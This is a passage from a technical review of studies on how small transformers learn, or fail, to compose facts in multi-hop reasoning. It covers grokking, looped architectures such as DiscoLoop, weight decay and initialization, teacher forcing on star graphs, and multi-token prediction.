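Activation patching and the logit lens suggested that, before the improvement, the model mostly linked "Russ, spouse, birthplace" directly to Showing, without going through Hay. Afterwards, its lower layers appeared to identify Hay and its upper layers to look up Hay's birthplace. So the model began with something like a shortcut and later replaced it, although the data stayed the same.

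Wang and colleagues explain this by how much each method has to store. Let $A$ be the number of atomic facts, $P$ the number of practiced ones, and $\phi$ the number of two-hop training facts per practiced fact. Then

$$N_{\text{memorize}} = A + \phi P \qquad\qquad N_{\text{compose}} \le 2A$$

A model that memorizes has to store every two-hop fact separately, while one that composes needs at most two copies of each atomic fact, one for each hop. With $\phi = 7.2$, the value in the main experiment, memorizing requires storing 313,600 facts and composing requires at most 80,000. Weight decay favors the method that stores less, and stronger weight decay sped up the change from memorizing to composing.

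A higher ratio of two-hop to atomic facts also makes memorizing less efficient. With a ratio of 18, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding more entities at the same ratio made little difference. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) applies this to questions about real entities from Wikipedia. It adds data to raise the ratio, then trains a model of the same size from scratch.

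None of this helped the model combine isolated facts, even after 2 million steps. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the missing second copy, since training does not push the model to store Hay's birthplace in the upper layers unless some two-hop fact in the data uses it there.

A comparison task supports this explanation. When asked which of two entities was older, the model also handled isolated facts. It can look up both ages at the same time in the same layers, so it needs only one copy of each fact.

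### What a fact has to have been used for

Wang and colleagues tested combinations in which both facts were isolated. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, also tested combinations of one isolated and one practiced fact. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, later found the same pattern in a similar world:

| First fact (Russ's spouse) | Second fact (Hay's birthplace) | Can the model combine them? |
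|---|---|---|
| Practiced | Practiced | Yes, after long training |
| Isolated | Practiced | Largely, after even longer training |
| Practiced | Isolated | No |
| Isolated | Isolated | No |

Ye and colleagues then tested whether the model needed practice using a fact in the second position specifically, or whether practice in any position was enough. They removed some facts from the second position of every training combination but left them in the first. The model failed the test questions that needed those facts in the second position, while its other answers were unaffected. The more often a fact appeared in the second position in the training data, the sooner the model learned to use it there.

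An isolated fact can work as the first fact in a two-hop question because a transformer reads from left to right. After "Russ, spouse", its hidden state is the same whether the text stops there or continues with "birthplace", so learning the isolated fact trains the same state that the two-hop question uses. Nothing comparable happens for the second fact. Ye and colleagues call the success with isolated first facts illusory because it depends on this overlap. That seems too strong, since the model still has to identify Hay and use the result. But the success is fragile, since it appeared when 20% of the facts were isolated and disappeared when half of them were.

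Their measurements also suggest that decoding is less reliable as evidence of reasoning. Early in training, the logit lens recovered the bridge entity in 92% of cases for practiced facts, even though the model could answer very few new two-hop questions. A better sign of success was whether the model represented Hay similarly in every question that led to it.

Zhang and colleagues propose a more detailed explanation for why the second fact fails. When the model answers "Hay, birthplace", its lower layers find Showing and its upper layers only pass the answer on, so the upper layers are not trained to look up facts about Hay. In support of this, a linear formula could predict the model's final state from its state at layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions.

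After normal training, they gave the upper layers this practice directly by training only layer 5 and above on the isolated facts, with the model's hidden states for "Hay" and "birthplace" as input instead of the words. Accuracy on the questions the model had failed improved substantially, even though this extra training included no two-hop examples.

These results may explain some of the behavior of larger models. Balesni and colleagues' fine-tuned models could combine an invented fact with a real one but not with another invented one, perhaps because the real facts had already appeared as second hops in pre-training text. This would also fit the suggestion that models do better on countries than on years in SOCRATES because they get more practice combining facts about countries during pre-training.

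### Longer chains need far more examples

Even when every fact is practiced, longer chains are much harder to learn. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained GPT-2 models on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", with up to four hops. In their larger world, questions start from one of 100 people and can use any of 20 relations at each hop, so there are $100 \times 20^k$ possible questions with $k$ hops. These are the numbers of training questions that were enough for at least 80% accuracy on new ones:

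| Hops | Possible questions | Enough without easier questions | Enough after training on easier questions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | – |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |

The last column leaves out the easier questions. The model first trained on two-hop questions, then on two- and three-hop questions together, and so on. Training on all the lengths from the start helped much less. Patching suggested that each stage built on the previous one, because the model looked up each successive entity in a higher layer and learned the early lookups first.

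Yao and colleagues conclude that the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of hops. This is a reasonable summary, but it rests on three chain lengths and a few data sizes. In their smaller world, with ten relations, the amount needed grew by a factor of 20 instead of 100 from two hops to four. The share of possible questions that the model needed to see fell, from half to an eighth in the larger world.

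They attribute the growth to the number of possible combinations of relations. When they allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, a four-hop model needed no more than the original 20,000 questions. A shortcut could also explain this result. With the first two relations fixed, each starting person always leads to the same entity after two hops, so the model could memorize that link and skip the step in between.

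Ordinary text is unlikely to include millions of examples of one kind of four-hop question. If the same requirements apply to pre-training, training on such text would tend to favor memorizing the few combined facts it contains.

### New questions that resemble old ones

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model can answer questions about new combinations of practiced facts by substitution, so correct answers do not always show that it combined the facts. Suppose Hay is both Russ's spouse and Ann's teacher. A model may learn that "Russ's spouse" and "Ann's teacher" have the same birthplace and employer. If its training data also includes which university Ann's teacher attended, the model can give the same answer for Russ's spouse without ever having seen Hay's name.

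More precisely, two fragments $a$ and $a'$ are interchangeable at strength $k$ if the training data shows them in at least $k$ shared contexts $c$, and in all of these

$$f(a, c) = f(a', c)$$

where $f$ gives the right answer. A new question is "covered" if a chain of such swaps connects it to a training question. In a world with 50 tokens and 10,000 training examples, accuracy rose with the strength of the evidence for the swaps. On questions outside the coverage, it stayed at chance however long the model trained.

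This fits a result from Ye and colleagues, whose model learned to answer new two-hop questions even when its training data contained no atomic facts. Substitution is more flexible than memorizing each answer. Chang and colleagues found that the model internally grouped fragments with the same bridge entity. But substitution can't use a fact about Hay unless some training combination has used it.

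*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) describes another way a test can look harder than it is. The paper's models apply a sequence of operations to a string of letters. Two of the operations are sorting the letters alphabetically and shifting each one a place forward, so that *a* becomes *b* and *z* becomes *a*. "Sort, then shift" and "shift, then sort" give the same result for any string without a *z*, which is about four fifths of random six-letter strings. A model trained on one sequence can therefore appear to have worked out the other.

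When the researchers removed such overlaps between training and test data, the accuracy of models trained only on final answers fell to near zero. They used a strict filter, treating two sequences as equivalent if their results matched on as little as 1% of inputs. Even so, the finding suggests that some earlier successes came from new sequences that computed functions already seen in training. Pruthi and colleagues also found that models, including those trained to write out intermediate results, did worse when an operation appeared in different positions in training and testing.

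### Arithmetic with steps in a fixed or varied order

A model can use memorized links to answer questions about people, so Lin and colleagues used arithmetic instead. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 on problems such as "a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, what is c?", with up to five steps. The arithmetic wraps around at 23, as a clock does at 12, which keeps the numbers small. They removed test problems whose earlier steps, other than the first, had appeared in training, so that the model couldn't reuse a memorized intermediate result.

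When the steps always came in the order of the calculation, the model solved every problem of up to five steps. It also solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems, although it had trained on neither length. Patching showed intermediate results passing from each step to the next. When the researchers stopped each token from attending to anything before the current step, the model lost the ability completely.

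This success did not carry over to varied data. A model trained on the same problems with the steps shuffled got only about 40% of five-step problems right, even when the test problems were in the normal order. It relied on the shortcut described earlier, chaining the numbers regardless of their roles, which fails when a step subtracts a variable, as in "b = 3 − a". Its accuracy on five-step problems in the normal order depended heavily on how many steps were like this:

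| Steps that subtract a variable | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 92% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 4 | 3% |

The number of steps that subtracted a variable made little difference to the model trained on a fixed order. Four older large models, including GPT-4o, showed the same weakness as the shuffled model when they had to answer immediately. GPT-4o's accuracy on three-step problems fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when two of the steps subtracted a variable. It did better than that on nine-step problems with no such steps, so the total number of steps was not the main difficulty.

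The shuffled model's shortcut is unusual because it failed even on problems like those in its training data. About a quarter of the steps after the first subtract a variable, so only about a third of five-step problems have no such step. The model seems to have learned a method that worked some of the time because it couldn't learn the full one.

In Kawata and colleagues' copying task, varied data instead favored the general method, which is equally simple for every gap. Shuffling the steps of a calculation makes the general method harder, because the model has to keep track of which variable is which. The model trained on a fixed order never had to do this, since each variable always came from the previous step, so it would presumably fail on shuffled problems too.

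### A hundred thousand invented people

The experiments so far use strings of symbols or very simple sentences. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) introduced more natural training data, invented biographies, and tested models with questions about the people in them. These models could not correctly answer whether someone was born in an even-numbered month unless they first wrote down the month.

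*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) extended this method to two-hop questions. The researchers invented 100,000 people and divided them into two groups of 50,000. Each person has a birthday, birth city, university, major, company and city of work, as well as one friend and one enemy from their own group.

The researchers pre-trained the model on five differently worded biographies of every person. In most versions of the experiment, the pre-training data also included text that combined facts, but only about the first group (the "exposed" people). The other 50,000 (the "held-out" people) never appeared in a combination as the head, bridge or answer entity. After pre-training, the researchers fine-tuned the model on questions about three quarters of the exposed people, then tested it on the remaining quarter and on the held-out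 people.

Without any added text, the model answered about 97% of questions about single facts and about 1% of two-hop questions. Larger versions of GPT-2, with up to 774 million parameters, did no better on two-hop questions about held-out people. The researchers then tried nine kinds of added text. One kind states a combined fact without naming the friend: "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford." Another names the friend: "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford." They also wrote the same facts as triples, a bare database format such as "Marcus Halloway, friend's birth city, Ashford". These are the results for GPT-2:

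| Added text about exposed people | Two-hop, exposed people | Two-hop, held-out people | Single facts, held-out people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts as triples | 1% | 1% | 97% |
| Sentences, friend unnamed | 54% | 1% | 75% |
| Sentences, friend named | 2% | 2% | 89% |
| Triples, friend unnamed | 71% | 1% | 40% |
| Triples, friend named | 2% | 2% | 37% |
| Triples, both versions | 69% | 1% | 48% |
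| Sentences, both versions | 68% | 1% | 79% |
| Sentences and triples, both versions | 76% | 1% | 82% |
| All of the above | 71% | 1% | 80% |

No kind of added text helped with held-out people, and forgetting can't explain the failure. The model did often forget single facts about these people, as the last column shows, and combined text made up 70% of the training data in most of these versions, which left less room for biographies. But when Karmim and colleagues counted only questions for which the model could state both single facts, its score for held-out people was still zero. They also repeated the experiment with a model built like Meta's Llama. With unnamed triples, it recalled 99% of the single facts about held-out people but answered only 1% of the two-hop questions correctly.

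#### What the exposed people's scores measure

The 76% may not show that the right text can teach a model to compose facts, because the text with unnamed friends states the combined facts outright. A model trained on "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" can answer "Where was Marcus Halloway's friend born?" by recalling that sentence. Even though the question was new, the model had probably seen the fact in training. Karmim and colleagues themselves suggest that the model learned "entity-specific associations" rather than a general way to combine facts.

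Other results fit this explanation. Text that named the friend did not help on its own, perhaps because a model can predict "Ashford" from "Delia Crane" without linking it to Marcus Halloway. The same would happen if the model could learn to compose, because such text gives it no practice in finding the friend. Accuracy on three-hop questions, whose answers the added text never stated, stayed at 1–2% even for exposed people.

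The paper's more detailed results give the strongest clue that the model was not composing facts. With the best mixture of text, it could name an exposed person's friend or enemy only 60% of the time, yet it correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about exposed people. When the researchers counted only questions for which it knew both single facts, its two-hop score fell to 60%. A model that composed the facts should have done better on those questions. However, the paper also reports 99% on single facts for the same mixture, which is hard to reconcile with 60% for friends and enemies, so these comparisons need some caution.

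The design may have encouraged memorizing. Karmim and colleagues describe their setting as favorable to composition because so much of the text was combined. But the important factor in Wang and colleagues' experiments was the number of different two-hop facts per atomic fact. Each invented person has 8 atomic facts and at most 16 two-hop facts, a ratio of at most 2, compared with 7.2 in Wang and colleagues' main experiment. By their calculation, composing would save a third of the storage in Karmim and colleagues' setting and about three quarters in their own. A world with more relations between people might have given the exposed group a better chance to learn composition, though Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the held-out group would still have failed.

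### Putting facts where the second hop needs them

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, found a way to make isolated facts work without adding any combinations that use them. They started from the position of each token. In a two-hop question, the relation "birthplace" is the third token, and the model has worked out Hay by the second. In the atomic fact, "Hay" comes first and "birthplace" second. They therefore presented every atomic fact again with a meaningless placeholder in front:

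| Training example | First token | Second token | Third token | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic fact | Hay | birthplace | – | Showing |
| Two-hop fact | Russ | spouse | birthplace | Showing |
| Atomic fact, shifted | placeholder | Hay | birthplace | Showing |

They used a smaller version of the world Wang and colleagues used, with 200 entities and 20 relations. Each entity had all 20 relations, giving 4,000 atomic facts, 5% of them isolated. The model still trained on two-hop facts made from practiced facts. Its accuracy on combinations of isolated facts stayed near zero with the original data, but with the shifted facts added, it rose late in training and reached 100%.

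They then removed parts of the new data to see which were necessary:

- **Practiced facts in the shifted format.** When only isolated facts appeared in this format, the model failed to combine them. Being in the right position was therefore not enough.
- **Some of the isolated facts in the shifted format.** When the researchers shifted only some isolated facts, the model succeeded only partially.
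- **All two-hop training examples.** Without these, the model couldn't combine even practiced facts.

Venuto and Venuto suggest that practiced facts act as a link. The model already uses them in the second step of two-hop questions, so it may handle them the same way in the shifted format. If isolated facts share that format, the model may learn to store them in the same place as the practiced ones. This explanation is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' success in training the upper layers directly, but Venuto and Venuto measured only accuracy, not where the model stored the facts.

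They also tried the identity bridge, which trains a model to repeat each entity's name. In a simpler task, it had produced correct two-hop answers without any two-hop training. They could not reproduce this effect, and accuracy on new two-hop questions stayed at zero for both practiced and isolated facts. They call their test a conceptual adaptation rather than an exact replication. Their world is also more complex, which may explain the failure. It has 20 relations that can appear at either hop, while the original task had at most nine at the first hop and one at the second. Their own method seems to work differently from the identity bridge, because it depends on two-hop examples.

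In a larger world with 2,000 entities and 200 relations, the model began to combine isolated facts but did not reach full accuracy in the same number of steps. Shifting only some of the isolated facts had no visible benefit there. Venuto and Venuto expect longer training to close the gap, but they lacked the computing resources to test this.

Accuracy alone also can't show that the model went through Hay. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added two-hop training examples that used isolated facts in the second position only. The model's accuracy later rose as it typically does in grokking, but the logit lens did not show the right bridge entity behind its answers. When the researchers taught this model new facts, it memorized them but couldn't combine them with old ones.

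Ye and colleagues showed that the logit lens is an imperfect guide, and He and colleagues used models that share the same weights across layers. But He and colleagues' test with new facts doesn't depend on decoding, and it would be a good next step for Venuto and Venuto's model. In their experiments, models that went through the bridge entity could immediately use a new fact in the first position, but not in the second. A model must be able to use a new fact in the first position to answer the Olympic question after the host changes.

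### How far the two results conflict

Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can compose only if its pre-training data includes combinations. Venuto and Venuto's model, however, combined facts that never appeared in any combination in its training data. If Karmim and colleagues' conclusion applies to each individual fact, this result contradicts it.

But Venuto and Venuto held out facts, while Karmim and colleagues held out people. Each entity in Venuto and Venuto's world has 20 facts, of which only one on average is isolated, so almost every entity also appears in many training combinations. The model may already have a representation of Hay that it can use for a second hop, and lack only Hay's birthplace stored where that hop can use it. Karmim and colleagues' held-out people never appear in a training combination, so the model is never trained to use them as a bridge.

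Venuto and Venuto also gave the model a form of practice with the isolated facts that it never received with the held-out people. The model combined all of the isolated facts only when all of them appeared in the shifted format, so it had not learned a general ability to use known facts for the second hop. This agrees with Ye and colleagues' finding that the model needs practice using each fact in that role. The two studies disagree on whether this practice has to involve combining facts, and Venuto and Venuto show that it doesn't, at least in a world of 4,000 facts.

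It is less clear how this would work in ordinary language, where the second hop has no fixed position. In Karmim and colleagues' world, the closest equivalent might be a sentence such as "Someone's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford", which puts a fact about Delia Crane after the word "friend" without saying whose friend she is. Researchers could add such sentences for everyone while still giving combined facts only for exposed people.

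If the model then answered two-hop questions about held-out people, it would not need to see combined facts about them either. If it still failed, a person might have to appear in at least some combined facts, or the model might have only memorized the answers about exposed people without learning a method it could apply to others. To tell which, researchers would also have to leave some combined facts about exposed people out of the training text and check whether the model could work them out.

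## Training small models with a different architecture, size or objective

Venuto and Venuto made isolated facts usable by presenting every fact a second time, in the position where a second hop would need it. Changing the model instead of the data may make this repetition unnecessary. Researchers have tried reusing a transformer's layers, varying its size, constraining its weights and training it to predict more than the next token.

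### Using the same layers again

Each layer of a standard transformer has its own weights, so if only the early layers have learned where Hay was born, the later ones can't look it up for the second hop.

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, avoids this by using the same block of layers several times:

$$h^{(k+1)} = f_\theta(h^{(k)})$$

Here $h^{(k)}$ stands for the hidden states after $k$ loops, and $f_\theta$ is the block of layers with weights $\theta$. The first loop can identify Hay, and the second can look up Hay's birthplace in the layers that already store it.

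Kohli and colleagues tested it in a world like that of the grokking experiments, with 2,000 entities and 40,000 atomic facts, 5% of them isolated. Their models ran a block of four layers in one, two, four or eight loops. The one-loop model, which is an ordinary four-layer transformer, never learned to combine isolated facts. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as the two-loop model, didn't either. The two-loop model learned to do so after about 7,000 epochs (complete runs through the training data), and the four-loop model after about 2,000.

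The looped models first memorized the training questions, then learned to combine practiced facts, and only much later learned to combine isolated ones. In the memorizing stage, the logit lens showed the right answers but no reliable sign of the bridge entity. So the looped models still learned direct links at first, but with long training they replaced these links with a method that also worked for isolated facts.

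### More hops than in training

Kohli and colleagues also tested whether looped models could follow longer chains than they had trained on. They used 200 entities and 10 relations, and made each relation a permutation to remove the shortcut behind the false success at 80 hops. They added longer chains to the training data only once a model could answer 95% of new questions at the current length.

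A model with six loops learned chains of up to 13 hops this way, and one with eight loops learned up to 16. When the researchers ran them for more loops at test time, the six-loop model solved chains of up to 17 hops and the eight-loop model up to 24. Part of that difference arose because the eight-loop model had trained on longer chains. But when both trained on chains of up to 12 hops, the eight-loop model still reached 19 hops and the six-loop model only 14. Extra loops did not help models that had trained with four or fewer.

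Memorization is an unlikely explanation, because the number of possible questions grows tenfold with each hop but every chain length had 15,000 training questions. One model, trained with a varying number of loops, took 1.3 million training steps to learn chains of up to four hops, then fewer than about 8,000 for each further hop. Yao, Du and colleagues had found that ordinary GPT-2 models need far more examples for each additional hop. A model that has learned one reasoning step it can repeat should need little extra training for longer chains, as this one did.

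Extra loops help only up to a point. As loops are added, the right answer's lead over its closest competitor grows and then shrinks, which Kohli and colleagues call overthinking. The model with a varying number of loops did not improve further on longer chains beyond 15 loops. The results also depended on the starting weights. Kohli and colleagues normally set some of these to zero, so that each loop initially left the hidden states unchanged. Of five runs of the same model with standard starting weights, one gained steadily from extra loops, one gained nothing, and three gained at first and then got worse.

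### A bridge the next loop can't use

In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave looped models a harder test. They created two separate groups of 500 entities that shared the same 50 relations. The models trained on all 10,000 atomic facts, but on two-hop questions about the first group only. The second group therefore never appeared in a combination during training, like the held-out people in Karmim and colleagues' experiment. In Kohli and colleagues' world, where only 5% of facts were isolated, nearly every entity appeared in some combination.

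A model with two loops answered 71.1% of new questions about the first group and 8.3% about the second. It seemed to have the information required to answer both. After the first loop, the logit lens gave the right bridge entity a probability of almost 1 for both groups, and the model could recall every atomic fact in a single loop.

Fu and colleagues traced the failure to the form in which the bridge entity reached the second loop. The model learned Hay's birthplace from Hay's embedding, the fixed list of numbers it starts from when it reads the token "Hay". After "Russ, spouse", the hidden state can produce the output "Hay" but isn't very similar to that embedding. The cosine similarity between the two (1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated) averaged 0.33 for the first group and 0.27 for the second.

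They tested this explanation without any retraining by changing the state between the two loops:

$$h \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,e(\hat{b})$$

Here $\hat{b}$ is the entity that the model ranks highest after the first loop, $e(\hat{b})$ is its embedding, rescaled to a standard size, and $\alpha$ sets how much of it to mix in. With $\alpha = 0.1$, accuracy on the second group rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. With $\alpha$ around 0.5, accuracy on both groups approached 100%. This is strong evidence for the paper's explanation, because the model's weights stayed the same and the added information was the model's own prediction.

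Their new architecture, DiscoLoop, does something similar after every loop except the last:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\,\text{Norm}\Big(\sum_v p_v(h)\,e(v)\Big)$$

The sum is an average of all the token embeddings, weighted by the probability $p_v(h)$ that the model currently gives each token. If the model gives Hay a probability near 1, the average is close to Hay's embedding. DiscoLoop reached near-perfect accuracy on both groups, while an ordinary transformer with twice as many separate layers stayed below 20% on the first and near zero on the second. On three-hop questions about the second group, DiscoLoop got about 65% right, and the other two models got almost none. When the researchers wrote the facts as simple English sentences, DiscoLoop got about 95% of the two-hop questions about the second group right.

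Fu and colleagues also saw a shortcut form and disappear. Early in training, both looped models could answer nearly all the two-hop training questions after one loop, which suggests that they had memorized direct links. This ability later collapsed, just as accuracy on new questions rose, and the change came sooner and more sharply in DiscoLoop. A similar change would be ideal for the Olympic question, where the training text states the combined fact but the model should still learn to go through Japan. However, nobody changed a fact afterwards to see whether the model's answers changed accordingly. A direct link could also survive without showing up in the output after the first loop.

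Karmim and colleagues found that models could not combine facts about people who never appeared in combined text. Fu and colleagues' ordinary transformer failed in the same way, but DiscoLoop succeeded, so the need for combined text seems to come partly from the architecture. However, nobody has yet tried DiscoLoop on Karmim and colleagues' biographies, which are more varied than Fu and colleagues' sentences.

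Fu and colleagues also pre-trained three models with 440 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of educational web pages and mathematics. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5 across seven standard benchmarks, compared with 49.3 for a plain looped model. The difference is small, each model was trained only once, and none of the benchmarks tests specifically for shortcuts.

### How large a model needs to be

Looping gives a model more computation without more parameters. Adding parameters gives it more room to store facts and to memorize answers it could have worked out. In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest model that could infer unseen facts as well as any larger one.

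The researchers trained their models on single facts that follow hidden rules. For example, if A is B's father and B is C's father, then A is C's grandfather. They left out some facts that the rules imply and asked the models to pick the missing entity from ten options. This is harder in one way than the two-hop questions above, because a question about C's grandfather doesn't mention the two "father" steps, so the model has to discover the rule as well as apply it.

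Researchers trained models with between 0.3 million and 1.3 billion parameters on FB15K-237, a collection of 310,116 facts from Google's former Freebase database. After long training, larger models had lower loss on the training facts. Loss on unseen facts fell as models got larger but then rose again, so the largest models were worse at inferring new facts than some smaller ones.

This doesn't mean that larger models always reason worse. The rise appeared only after prolonged training. When Wang and colleagues took each model's best result from any point in training, the larger models could match the best smaller ones, and with shorter training they often did better. The researchers define the optimal size as

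$$N^* = \min\{N : \ell_{\text{best}}(N) \le \ell^* + \varepsilon\}$$

where $\ell_{\text{best}}(N)$ is the lowest loss on unseen facts that a model with $N$ parameters ever reaches, $\ell^*$ is the lowest that a model of any size reaches, and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. "Optimal" therefore means the smallest size that is good enough. A larger model is not worse if someone stops its training in time.

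#### Graph search entropy

To find out what determines the optimal model size, Wang and colleagues generated artificial worlds and varied one feature at a time. Adding facts, entities or types of relation raised the optimal size. Adding rules changed the accuracy but barely affected the optimal size, so most of the parameters probably represent the facts and their connections.

They summarize a world's complexity with a measure called graph search entropy. Imagine walking from entity to entity along the facts that connect them, choosing steps so that the route is as unpredictable as possible. The measure is

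$$H(G) = N_e\left(\log_2 \lambda + H_r\right)$$

$N_e$ is the number of entities. $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of connections, roughly the number of ways to continue a long walk at each step. $H_r$ is the average uncertainty, in bits, about which relation the next step will use.

Suppose there are 1,000 entities, each connected to four others by four different relations. Then $\lambda = 4$, so the choice of entity contributes 2 bits per step. The choice of relation contributes another 2 bits, so the total for all 1,000 entities is 4,000 bits. If all four connections used the same relation, $H_r$ would be zero and the total would be 2,000 bits.

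Across the artificial worlds, the optimal size rose by about 124 parameters for each extra bit, which gives the figure of 0.008 bits per parameter (1 ÷ 124). A straight line fitted to these results explained 85% of the variation in optimal size and came close to predicting the optimal size for FB15K-237.

Wang and colleagues contrast their figure with an earlier estimate that models can memorize about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. The two figures measure different kinds of information, so their ratio doesn't show that reasoning takes 250 times as much capacity as memorizing. The researchers also caution that their results don't apply directly to pre-training on ordinary text.

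The multiple-choice test may not measure reasoning alone either. The nine wrong options were random entities, so a model could often rule out several just by knowing what kind of entity a relation leads to. Choosing wrong options of the same kind as the right answer would prevent this.

### Weight decay and small starting weights

Wang and colleagues trained their models without weight decay. This may have made the overfitting worse, because weight decay helped models move from memorizing to composing in the grokking experiments.

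The size of a model's random starting weights can have a similar effect. In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to apply two operations to a number, each chosen from add 5, add 1, subtract 2 and subtract 8. The training data covered every ordered pair except "subtract 8, then subtract 2". The researchers deliberately labeled the reverse order, "subtract 2, then subtract 8", as subtracting 6 in total instead of the correct 10.

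A model that had learned the separate operations would subtract 10 for the missing pair, while one that treated the two orders as the same would subtract 6. Models with small starting weights tended to subtract 10, and models with larger ones tended to subtract 6. Deep models with even larger starting weights did poorly on the pairs they had trained on.

The researchers argue that small weights have to grow before a model can represent anything complicated, so training settles on the solution that needs the fewest separate functions. Here, that means learning the four operations rather than the ten pairs they form when order doesn't matter. This resembles the argument that composing facts takes less storage than memorizing every combination. Their main comparison used the best result from nine learning rates for each setting, so it is better evidence of which solutions a model can reach than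 of which one it usually reaches.

*Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2025) reports that small starting weights and stronger weight decay favor solutions that handle new combinations. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) adds that the timing of weight decay can matter as much as the amount. On an artificial composition task, applying weight decay during a single quarter of training gave 93% out-of-distribution accuracy, compared with 91% for applying it throughout. The same total amount of weight decay worked five to nine times better in the middle of training than at the start. Moving the start of the window by 100 steps could raise average accuracy from 15% (chance) to 61%.

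In the same experiments, very small starting weights narrowed the range of conditions under which the model learned to reason, which is evidence against making them as small as possible. These settings can determine whether a small model memorizes or composes, but the right values may be hard to find without already having a good test for shortcuts.

Small starting weights and weight decay may help for the same reason as DiscoLoop. In Lin and colleagues' identity-bridge experiments, both methods brought the hidden states for "Russ, spouse" and "Hay" closer together. With small starting weights, accuracy on new questions rose as these states moved closer. Fu and colleagues produced a similar match by mixing in the embedding directly.

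### How next-token prediction can teach a shortcut

Restraining the weights makes some solutions easier to reach, but Balesni and colleagues note that the usual training objective still rewards only the right output. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a task in which this objective steers a model away from the intended reasoning.

The task is to find a path through a star graph, in which several separate paths start at the same point. Suppose one path runs 5 → 8 → 1 → 4 and another runs 5 → 2 → 9 → 7. The prompt lists the six links in random order, then gives the start (5) and the goal (7). The model must write 5, 2, 9, 7.

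In ordinary training, the model sees the correct earlier part of the answer when it predicts each token, even if it would have got that part wrong itself. This is called teacher forcing, and it makes all but one of the choices trivial:

| Node to predict | Part of the answer already visible | Easy rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | None, because 5 leads to both 8 and 2 |
| 9 | 5, 2 | Follow the only link from 2 |
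| 7 | 5, 2, 9 | Follow the only link from 9 |

The simplest full solution is to work backward from the goal, going from 7 to 9, then to 2, then to 5. A model that did this would correctly begin with 2. But it can predict 9 and 7 by following links forward, and once it has learned to do so, predicting those nodes no longer trains it to work backward. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after the horse, because the model relies on a cue from its teacher.

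The model can learn the real method only from the first choice, where it gets no credit for partial progress. If the method takes three steps and each could be any of ten simple operations, there are $10^3 = 1{,}000$ possible sequences, and a sequence with one wrong step does no better than one with three. Bachmann and Nagarajan proved, under some assumptions, that the time needed to find the right sequence grows exponentially with the number of steps.

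The researchers trained several models on 200,000 graphs, including Mamba, which isn't a transformer, and a pre-trained GPT-2. The models fitted the training data but did no better than guessing on new graphs, with about 50% accuracy on graphs with two paths and 20% on graphs with five. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models almost always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

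Unlike most of the shortcuts described so far, this one fails even on new cases built exactly like the training cases. It works in training only because the model is given the correct first node, which it must choose itself in the test. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, since the forward rule fits every later node in every graph.

The models were capable of solving the task. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained them to write the path in reverse, even models without pre-training succeeded, because each node then has only one possible predecessor. Hiding the correct earlier nodes during training also worked on some of the easier graphs, but on most graphs it made the task so hard that the models couldn't fit the training data. According to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), it was still unknown whether a standard language model could learn the original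 task with teacher forcing.

### Predicting several tokens at once

A less drastic remedy is multi-token prediction, which DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. At each position $t$, the model predicts the next $k$ tokens instead of one, and the loss is the average over all of them:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k}\log p_m(x_{t+m} \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

With $k = 2$, the model in the example has to predict both 2 and 9 when it has seen only the starting node. It can't get 9 by following the link from 2, because it hasn't seen 2 yet. The extra predictions are needed only in training, so the finished model can still generate one token at a time.

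Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, tested multi-token prediction on star graphs with two paths of five nodes. After 500,000 training examples, predicting one extra token raised accuracy from 50% to 100%. They then tried binary trees, where every node before the end has two onward links, so a model can no longer cheat by following links forward. Ordinary next-token training began to succeed on these, which supports Bachmann and Nagarajan's explanation. Multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, especially with little data or a small model, so blocking the cheat can't be its only benefit.

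The gains on two other puzzles were very uneven. Countdown asks for a way to combine given numbers to reach a target. 3-SAT asks for a set of true or false values that satisfies a list of conditions:

| Tokens predicted at once | Countdown | 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 28.2% |
| 3 | 63.2% | 69.5% |
| 4 | 62.1% | 63.1% |
| 7 | 64.9% | 87.5% |

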